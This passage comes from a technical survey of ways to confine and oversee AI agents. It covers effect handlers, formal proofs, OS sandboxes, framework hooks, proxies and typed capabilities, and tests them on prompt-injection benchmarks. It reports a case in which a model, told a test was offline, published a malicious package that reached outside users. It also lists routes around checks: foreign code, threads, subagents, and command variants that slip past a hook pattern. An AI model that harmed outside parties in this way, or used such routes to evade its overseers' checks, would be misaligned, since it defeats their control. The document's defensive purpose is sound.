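A check at that point is too late to stop a theft, because the plug-in may already have read a password file and sent it away. SCIO* therefore also checks each of the plug-in's input and output operations before it runs. In the example, the plug-in may open files only in one folder and may read and close only files it opened. It can write only by calling a function that the server provides. The server can keep running after a forbidden operation because the operation returns an error, much as a handler clause resumes with "denied".

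The plug-in can't skip these checks, because its only input and output functions are the ones SCIO* passes to it. Its type contains a variable that stands for the operations it may use, and the plug-in has to type-check for every value of that variable, including the one that permits no operations. A direct call to F*'s own file functions wouldn't type-check for that value, so the compiler rejects any plug-in that contains one. Koka's scoped effects similarly use a type variable to keep handler names from escaping.

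Andrici and colleagues prove in F* that the linked program's whole sequence of inputs and outputs obeys a stated rule. They also prove that the plug-in has no more power to attack the server than code written for the original, stricter interface would have.

Both results assume that the plug-in is written in a subset of F*, has no side effects other than input and output, and always terminates. Agent code in Python meets none of these conditions by default. The guarantee may also fail to hold once the program is compiled. *Misquoted No More* (2026) notes that the usual translation from F* to an executable language is unverified, and that verified programs lose their formal guarantees when linked with unverified code. It offers a secure translation, but so far only from programs with file input and output to a small model language.

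### A proof for governed handlers

*Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* (McCann, 2026) works directly with effect handlers. McCann works at Mashin, whose system for AI workflows wraps each handler in a check. The paper's model has 14 kinds of action, including model calls, web requests and file operations. The proof assistant Rocq checked all 454 theorems.

McCann represents a program as a tree of operations and their possible answers, and defines when a tree is safe. At any moment the program either has permission to act or doesn't, and it starts without:

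```
the program finishes      always safe
a check                   safe if both branches are safe
                          ("yes" gives permission, "no" takes it away)
an action                 safe only with permission, which it uses up
```

The main theorem is that, for every program in the model and every handler, wrapping the handler in Mashin's check produces a tree that meets the definition of safe, so each action has its own approval immediately before it.

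But the definition doesn't mention how the check decides, so a check that approves everything also satisfies it. McCann uses such a check in another theorem to show that a program whose actions are all approved behaves as it would without the wrapper. If the overseer of the support program typed 100000 instead of 10000 in the refund rule, all 454 theorems would still hold and the $600 refund would go out.

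Refusal also works differently here than in earlier sections. In the model, a refused program runs forever without doing anything, which the real system detects with a time limit. The support program could therefore never mail its customer about the refusal. McCann acknowledges that an explicit "denied" may be preferable in some settings.

The safety theorems in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) assume that code in "pure" modules performs no input or output. A companion paper replaces that assumption with compilation to WebAssembly and certificates. McCann also says that the C code connecting the proved part to the rest of the system is unverified. The theorems don't cover actions that overlap in time, because the formal model has no true concurrency.

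Mashin compares the model with the running system on random inputs to look for differences. The two agreed on more than 70,000 inputs, but in an earlier round the 188th input exposed a bug in the code that manages permissions. The checks add almost no time. Over 50 runs, the median time was 0.23 milliseconds with them and 0.24 without.

### Confinement by the operating system

A program in any language needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. Linux can restrict which of these requests a process may make, and the restrictions also apply to its threads and every program it starts. A single set of restrictions can therefore block most ways of bypassing a handler, including through foreign code and child processes.

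*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox built for agent code. The sandbox, which Wang's company publishes, needs no administrator rights. The overseer lists the directories the code may read or write and the network addresses it may contact. The kernel enforces the fixed rules, and a separate supervisor process handles decisions that depend on the details of a call, such as the address of a new connection. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection, so another thread can't substitute a different address after the check.

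Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a program's start, and starting the same program in Docker, a widely used container system, took roughly 44 times as long as in Sandlock. When the supervisor handled every message, a short network exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20. Wang and Zheng also ran ten simple checks, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted directories or exceed a memory limit. Sandlock passed all ten, but none involved an attacker trying to break out. Sandlock doesn't protect against kernel bugs, and its designers recommend a small virtual machine instead for hostile code on a machine that several customers share.

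The Brown University command `ef`, by Lamprou and colleagues, is meant to protect against accidents. A user types `ef` in front of another command, which then runs with a private view of the file system. `ef` collects the command's changes in a temporary directory, lists them, and applies or discards them as the user chooses. The aider user who wanted to review a patch before any files changed could probably have used `ef` without changing aider.

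Across 23 tests, commands took between 1.0 and 8.3 times as long under `ef` as without it. The largest slowdowns were for very short commands such as `cp`, because the fixed time needed to set up the private view is a larger share of their run time. `ef` was between 1.3 and 225.7 times faster than Docker. Its design explicitly excludes complete mediation against programs that try to bypass it, so it can't replace Sandlock for code that an attacker may have influenced.

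Test runs need confinement too. Tan and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 had been told that a cybersecurity test was an offline simulation. A configuration error had left the internet reachable, and the model published a malicious package that affected outside users. Calling a run a mock, or wrapping it in `dry_run`, doesn't disconnect it from the network, so the overseer should also disable network access at the operating system level.

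### Dividing the work between the layers

The operating system can't enforce most of the overseer's rules, because it works with files and addresses. To Sandlock, the $40 and $600 refunds are two connections to the same service. It can also filter web requests by method, host and path, but for encrypted traffic only if the program accepts a special certificate, and the amount is in the body of the request. Each layer suits different rules:

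| Layer | Information it has | A rule it can enforce | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type checker | the program's text | no operation outside the permitted list | amounts, wrongly declared foreign code |
| Handler | operations, arguments and earlier requests | no refund above $100 | actions that aren't requests |
| Operating system | files, addresses and processes | only the host may contact the payment service | the meaning of a message |
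| Payment service | its own records | no refund larger than the unrefunded part of the order | mail, files and other services |

For code that a model has written, the safest arrangement is probably to run the agent code and the overseer's handlers in separate processes:

```
agent process                        host process
   agent code                           log, limit and approval handlers
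   no network, no payment key           network access, payment key
                   -- requests -->
                   <-- answers ---
```

The operating system lets the agent process reach anything outside itself only through a pipe, a channel for passing data between two processes. A small loop in the host process reads each request from the pipe, performs the matching operation inside the overseer's handlers, and writes the answer back. Even if the agent code overwrites its own memory or calls a C library, it can't change the refund count or pay a refund by itself. Threads and subagents inside the agent process must use the same pipe.

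This arrangement loses some of what handlers offer. The continuation that `approve_refunds` stores is now the rest of the host's loop, while the agent process waits for its answer. The host can still hold a refund for approval, but resuming the continuation twice doesn't work because the agent process would receive two answers to one request. A preview therefore has to run the whole script twice.

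Values also lose their types when they pass through the pipe. Inside one program, the type of `order` can guarantee that the value came from `read_ticket`. An order sent through the pipe arrives as plain data, which the agent process could have made up, so the host has to keep its own list of the orders the script has read.

If the overseer's own staff write the scripts, one process with typed operations is usually enough, since the aim is to catch mistakes. The second process is worth the extra work when a prompt injection could influence the code.

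### Comparing the handler's log with the system's

An overseer can test for missed actions by recording a run twice, once in the handlers' outer log and once at the level of the operating system. Sandlock can pass each new connection to a function that allows it and flags it for review. With the option `-t`, `ef` lists the files a command opens, in order. For the support program, the two records might look like this:

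```
handlers' outer log              system's record
read_ticket  881                 connection to tickets.example
refund       order_a   4000      connection to pay.example
refund       order_c   3500      connection to pay.example
send_mail    customer            connection to mail.example
                                 connection to 203.0.113.7
```

The last connection has no counterpart in the log, so something in the run acted without a request. A log entry with no matching connection usually means that a mock handled the request or that the host reused an open connection. Some entries in the system's record are harmless, since every program opens a few library files when it starts. The overseer can identify these by first recording a run of an empty script.

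Ordinary scripts may never use the routes that could bypass the handlers, so the test also needs a script that tries them deliberately. It should open a file directly, call a C function, start a shell, request a refund from a new thread, start a subagent and try to install a Git hook. Each attempt should either fail or appear in the handlers' log. The overseer should repeat the test after every update to the language, the host or a tool. A clean result covers only the routes the script tries. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* gives this limit of testing as its reason for using proofs.

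The payment service's statement is a better record of refunds than the list of connections, because one connection can carry several refunds. The day's refunds on the statement, minus any that staff paid by hand, should add up to the same total as the "paid" entries in the outer log. If the statement's total is still $600 higher, a refund has probably gone out without passing through the handlers.

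## Effect handlers compared with hooks, proxies and capabilities

Few people who build agents use effect handlers. Most use hooks, which are functions or scripts that an agent framework runs at fixed points, such as just before a tool call. An overseer can write the $100 refund rule as a hook in about a dozen lines of ordinary Python, so handlers have to offer something more to justify adopting a new language.

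### Hooks in three agent frameworks

Before nearly every tool call, Claude Code fires a `PreToolUse` event and runs the hooks registered for that tool, giving each one the tool's name and input. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* includes a hook that searches shell commands for `rm -rf`, which deletes a whole directory. If it finds that text, it returns "deny" with a reason, and Claude Code blocks the command and shows the model the reason. Otherwise the hook returns nothing, which doesn't count as approval, so the command still goes through the usual permission check.

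In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a hook can also change the tool's input or add information to the conversation. An unofficial copy of the Claude Code reference by jaan-to lists "ask" as another decision. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, a hook's denial holds even if the user has turned off permission prompts, but its "allow" can't override a settings rule that denies the call.

Strands Agents and Dapr Agents, two libraries for building agents, offer much the same choices under other names:

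| Choice | Claude Code | Strands Agents | Dapr Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the call run | allow | Proceed | Proceed |
| Block it and give a reason | deny | Deny | Deny |
| Change the arguments | updatedInput | Transform | Mutate |
| Ask a person | ask | Confirm | RequireApproval |

Dapr also has `Skip`, which returns a given result without running the tool, so a hook can mock a refund. Strands has `Guide`, which cancels the call and gives the model feedback on what to change.

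According to Strands Agents' *Interventions*, the library doesn't rely on plain hooks for this because they change the event directly. The framework therefore can't tell a firm refusal from advice to try again, and two hooks that change the same field silently overwrite each other. An intervention instead returns one of the five decisions. It also specifies whether a crash in its own code fails the run, lets the call go ahead or makes Strands deny the call.

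### Aegis, a firewall outside the agent

A hook belongs to one framework, so an organisation with agents in five frameworks has to write the refund rule five times. A proxy holds the rule in one service that all the agents consult. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a proxy that supports 14 frameworks. A developer adds one line to the agent's program to patch the library that the agent uses to contact its model. When the model's response contains a tool call, the patched library sends the call to the Aegis gateway and waits for a decision.

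The gateway extracts all text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and compares it with 22 patterns for known attacks, such as commands hidden in a database query. It then checks the call against the overseer's policies, which are written as JSON Schemas (a standard way to state which values data may contain). The gateway allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person. It also signs each log entry and includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so an auditor can detect later changes. The log handlers described earlier could use the same technique.

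To test Aegis, Yuan and colleagues assembled 48 attacks in seven categories, drawing on published techniques. Aegis blocked all 48 but also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries with a legitimate "or" condition. The median delay over 1,000 calls on a local installation was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to a model's response time.

The block rate is weak evidence of how well Aegis would stop new attacks, because the same people wrote the patterns and chose the attacks, and nobody tried to get around the patterns. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss variants it has no pattern for.

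The patterns don't help with refunds, because `refund(order_b, 60000)` contains nothing suspicious. The overseer would add a schema that caps `cents` at 10000, and the gateway would then block the $600 refund. But a schema describes a single call, so it can't limit the total for a ticket.

### The refund rule as a hook and as a handler

In Strands, a rule that asks a person about refunds above $100 could look like this:

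```
class RefundPolicy(InterventionHandler):
    name = "refund-policy"

    @property
    def on_error(self):
        return "deny"

    def before_tool_call(self, event):
        call = event.tool_use
        if call["name"] == "refund" and call["input"]["cents"] > 10000:
            return Confirm(prompt=f"Refund {call['input']}?")
        return Proceed()
```

The effect handler is a shorter way of writing `approve_refunds`, with `hold` standing for the lines that store the continuation and show the request to a person:

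```
handler refund_policy
    refund(order, cents; k) ->
        if cents > 10000
        then hold(order, cents, k)
        else k(refund(order, cents))
    return v -> finished(v)
```

If the model requests the three refunds as separate tool calls, the two rules have the same result. The $40 goes out, the $600 waits for a person, and the $35 follows. The hook is slightly better here, because `on_error` makes Strands deny the call if the hook crashes because `cents` is missing, whereas a handler needs explicit code for that case.

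A sceptic could therefore say that a hook already is an effect handler, one that resumes at most once. Each of Dapr's decisions corresponds to something a handler clause does:

| Dapr's decision | Equivalent in a handler clause |
|---|---|
| Proceed | `k(refund(order, cents))` |
| Mutate | `k(refund(order, new_cents))` |
| Skip | `k("paid")` |
| Deny | `k("denied")` |
| RequireApproval | store `k` and call it after the decision |

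The sceptic can add that only one of the overseer's handlers, `preview`, resumes a program twice, and that rerunning the script does nearly the same job.

An overseer gains almost nothing by switching to effect handlers if the agent makes one tool call at a time, so the case for handlers depends on agents that write code.

### What changes when the agent writes code

Hooks cover only the tool calls that the framework makes. If the model sends the whole support program to a tool that runs scripts, the framework makes one tool call, and the hook has to determine from the script's text which refunds will happen. Aegis has a similar limitation, which is that it doesn't cover calls made outside the patched library.

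Searching a script for dangerous actions is as unreliable as searching the string in `run_shell`. The hook in Anthropic's example returns nothing for `rm -r -f`, which does the same as `rm -rf`. In a talk written up in AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), the language designer Erik Meijer says Claude Code blanked one of his source files with a Perl command that didn't use `rm`.

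A framework can close this gap by making each function call in the script a separate tool call, so that the hook runs for every refund. An overseer should test this by putting a refund inside a script and checking whether the hook runs. If it does, the hook acts as an outermost handler, and the remaining differences are smaller.

Hooks and handlers differ in scope. Strands and Dapr attach hooks to a whole agent. Claude Code can also attach them to a skill (a reusable set of instructions) or a subagent. Hooks from its settings run inside subagents too, so Claude Code avoids the failure in Goose. A handler can cover a single function call. For example, a trusted function that passes the text of forwarded mail to agent code can run that code under a handler that limits refunds to $20. The usual limit applies again when the function returns. To do the same, a hook needs a separate record of which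 part of the program is running.

**Composition.** Dapr uses the first hook result other than `Proceed` and skips the remaining hooks. Suppose one hook removes card numbers from outgoing mail and another requires approval for mail to journalists. If the card hook runs first and finds a number in mail to a journalist, Dapr removes the number and sends the mail without approval. If the approval hook runs first, the approved mail goes out with the card number in it. To enforce both rules, the overseer has to combine them in one hook.

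With handlers, `mask_cards` forwards the changed mail to the approval handler, so both rules apply. Both also apply in Strands, because later interventions receive the changed version. Composition is therefore a reason to prefer handlers to Dapr's hooks, but there is little reason to prefer them to Strands on this basis.

Dapr also has a slot for hooks that run after a tool call, but it doesn't run them yet, so a Dapr hook can't log the payment service's response or subtract a declined refund from the count. Claude Code and Strands do run hooks after tool calls. In a handler, the same clause sends the request and receives the response, which makes the code for counting and logging simpler to write.

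A hook returns a decision, and the framework carries on from there. Unlike `preview`, a hook can't run the rest of a script under a mock. That ability is a real but narrow advantage of multi-shot handlers.

The Koka and Unison compilers can reject a whole program before it runs, whereas a hook runs only when the agent makes a call. This advantage comes from the type system, not from handlers. OCaml has handlers, but its compiler does not make this check. Language-Based Agent Control makes the check without using handlers.

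Meijer's proposal goes further than either. The model would return its program as a data structure made of operations and continuations, which another component can inspect before running anything. In the write-up's example, a plan can finish, read a file or delete a file. The model must supply a proof that the plan never deletes a file, and because the next step may depend on what a file contains, the proof has to cover every possible content. A handler can't check this because it can't look inside the continuation. The difficulty with Meijer's approach is that somebody must define "safe" precisely enough to prove. The write-up does this for deletion but includes no experiment with a real agent.

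### Passing permission as a value

Typed languages offer another way to control side effects. A program can receive permission to act as an ordinary value, called a capability, and code that doesn't hold the value can't perform the action. In Scala, the overseer could give agent code an object of this class:

```
class SmallRefunds(pay: Refunds^):
    def refund(order: Order, cents: Int): String =
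        if cents <= 10000 then pay.refund(order, cents)
        else "denied"
```

`Refunds` is the real connection to the payment service, and the `^` marks it as a capability. Agent code receives only the `SmallRefunds` object, so every refund it requests goes through the check.

The `refund` method serves the same purpose as a handler clause, but agent code can't intercept the call as `always_yes` did, because the call goes to a specific object regardless of the surrounding handlers. The drawback is that the method has no continuation, so it has to keep the whole program waiting while a refund is held for approval. To abandon the program, it has to raise an exception, which agent code may catch.

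Like a handler's name, an ordinary capability can remain usable after it is needed, because a program can store it or capture it in a function. Scala 3's experimental capture checking records in each value's type which capabilities the value can reach. A function of type `String ->{pay} String` may use `pay`, while one of type `String -> String` can't use any capability and so can't cause a side effect. This type shows which refund object the code may use, whereas an effect row shows that the code may request refunds.

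### TACIT: capabilities for agent code

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, an agent harness built on this feature. The model writes Scala snippets, and TACIT compiles each one before running it. The compiler rejects features such as reflection and unchecked casts, which could hide a capability from the type checker. TACIT is an MCP server, so existing agents, including Claude Code, can use it without changes.

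TACIT can also let the model work with secrets without seeing them. It wraps the content of protected files in a `Classified` type. Agent code can transform the content only with functions that hold no capabilities, so these functions can't print it, save it elsewhere or send it over the network. If the agent prints a classified value, the user sees the text but the model sees only asterisks. To summarise a secret contract, agent code passes it to a second, trusted model, whose answer is also classified.

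Reading the contract and contacting the model are both permitted, but letting data flow from the contract to the model is a leak. A hook or handler can't easily prevent this leak without labels on the data, and an operating-system sandbox can't prevent it either.

To test this protection, Odersky and colleagues set up a small software project with a directory of secrets. They paired each of 12 user tasks with each of 10 prompt injections and added 11 requests that were themselves malicious, some from a supposed administrator. Each model therefore had 131 trials, each run with and without the `Classified` type.

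| Model | Type protection | Trials without a leak (of 131) | User tasks completed (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | on | 131 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 129 | 100 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | on | 131 | 108 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | off | 120 | 106 |

The perfect scores are unsurprising, because the types are designed to prevent the leak that the test measures. The agents could still finish their work with protection on, which is more informative. Sonnet even completed more tasks that way, but Odersky and colleagues suggest this may be an artefact, since without protection Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

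On AgentDojo, one injection out of 1,926 counted as successful under TACIT. The agent had booked the right hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel, which triggered the benchmark's text match. The paper describes the number of tasks completed as comparable to CaMeL's, but with the model o4-mini-high, CaMeL did better in all four domains. In the workspace domain, it completed 81.4% of tasks against TACIT's 52.9%.

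### LACUNA: model calls inside a typed program

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same checks to a different design. As in ELBA, the program calls `agent` and the model writes the code for that place. LACUNA compiles the code as though a programmer had typed it there, so the code can use only the variables and capabilities available at that point.

The compiler accepts or rejects a snippet as a whole. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns a sentence where the program needs a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100. Python would have changed the balance before the error occurred.

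LACUNA blocked slightly fewer attacks than TACIT. On AgentDojo, 8 of 1,898 injections succeeded. Zhao and colleagues point out that the protection is only as tight as the set of capabilities a developer grants, and that an attacker can still steer the model into misusing a capability that the task needs. In the support program, an attacker who can influence the model could still get a $100 refund, and only a rule about that particular refund could prevent it.

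### Does typed code make agents worse at their tasks?

Both papers compared typed Scala with ordinary tool calling on τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations. The table shows the share of tasks solved. The retail rows are most similar to the support program. SWE-bench Lite consists of real software bugs.

| Harness | Model | Benchmark | Tool calls | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, retail | 53.3% | 57.0% |
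| TACIT | MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, retail | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| TACIT | DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, retail | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| TACIT | MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |
| LACUNA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | τ²-bench, retail | 80.9% | 58.8% |
| LACUNA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | τ²-bench, all four domains | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| LACUNA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | τ²-bench, all four domains | 33.2% | 29.1% |

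LACUNA scored 76.0% on 392 tasks, 14 percentage points below tool calling. That is a large drop, though the LACUNA paper calls the result "on par". TACIT also uses Scala, and its agents did slightly better with it than without it on the same benchmark, so Scala alone probably doesn't explain LACUNA's drop. The models differed, and LACUNA's ran with reasoning turned off and kept the conversation in program variables.

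With DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA also answered 27.1% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search tasks. The compiler rejected 8.6% of the snippets, and the agent needed 0.7 retries per question on average. Zhao and colleagues didn't run a tool-calling agent with the same model on this benchmark, so the result shows that the design works but not how it compares with tool calling.

In TACIT's runs on τ²-bench, between 0.3% and 7.9% of code snippets needed a retry, depending on the model and domain. Weak models may have far more trouble. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the compiler rejected 3.2% of snippets in the retail domain but 89% in telecom. Nothing unsafe ran, but the agent made little progress.

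### A handler that supplies a capability

An overseer doesn't have to choose between capabilities and handlers, because a handler can create the capability. With named handlers, the refund rule becomes:

```
function with_refunds(agent)
    with overseer <- refund_policy
        pay = (order, cents) -> overseer.refund(order, cents)
        agent(pay)
```

`always_yes` cannot reach `pay`, just as it could not reach `safe` earlier. The handler behind `pay` receives the continuation, unlike the method in `SmallRefunds`, so it can hold the $600 refund over a weekend. Koka's scoped effects or Scala's capture checking can stop agent code from keeping `pay` to use later.

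TACIT uses the same pattern for file access. Its `requestFileSystem` function creates a capability for one directory and passes it to a block of code, and the capability expires when the block returns. Odersky and colleagues leave rate limits and audit logs to future work and recommend attaching them to the capability's operations. A handler like the one above would be one way to do this.

### What adoption costs

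A hook needs no new language, and any security engineer who reads Python can review it. TACIT's shared part is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each new domain takes a few hundred more to declare its tools. Only the shared part requires knowledge of capture checking.

Koka takes more work to adopt. The overseer has to write the missing libraries and find programmers who can review a handler clause or take it over when its author leaves. Few programmers can do this, and a policy that only one person understands is hard to audit.

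It is not yet clear how well models write Koka or Unison. TACIT's results are encouraging, since capture checking is also rare in training data and a system prompt was enough for models to use it. But those models had already been trained on the rest of Scala. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of LACUNA's snippets were rejected because training data contains less Scala than Python, so models may do worse with Koka and Unison, which are rarer still.

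An overseer can avoid this problem by running the agent code and the handlers in separate processes, as described in the previous section. The model then writes Python, and only the host's policies are in OCaml or Koka. But no compiler checks the agent code's operations before the code runs.

### Which to use where

Hooks are the sensible choice for an agent that makes one tool call at a time. In Claude Code, the overseer should put them in the managed settings, where users and projects can't disable them. Dapr is reasonable if approvals may take days, as long as rules for the same tool share one hook.

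An organisation with agents in many frameworks may prefer a proxy like Aegis, mainly because it provides a single set of policies and a signed log. Aegis's attack patterns are a useful extra filter, but the overseer still has to write the rules about refunds.

Handlers are worth using when agents write scripts that take several consequential actions, the rules depend on earlier requests, and the organisation has people who can maintain the handlers. A support team that refunds whole batches of orders might qualify. If its staff know only Python, they can start with Wang's kind of handler, though no type checker will stop a forbidden operation.

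Capabilities tracked in types work best when an agent has to handle data that its model mustn't read, such as medical records or unpublished contracts. They also suit teams that already use Scala. In either case, an overseer should choose a model that writes Scala well and test it on the actual task, because the share of rejected snippets can differ widely between domains.
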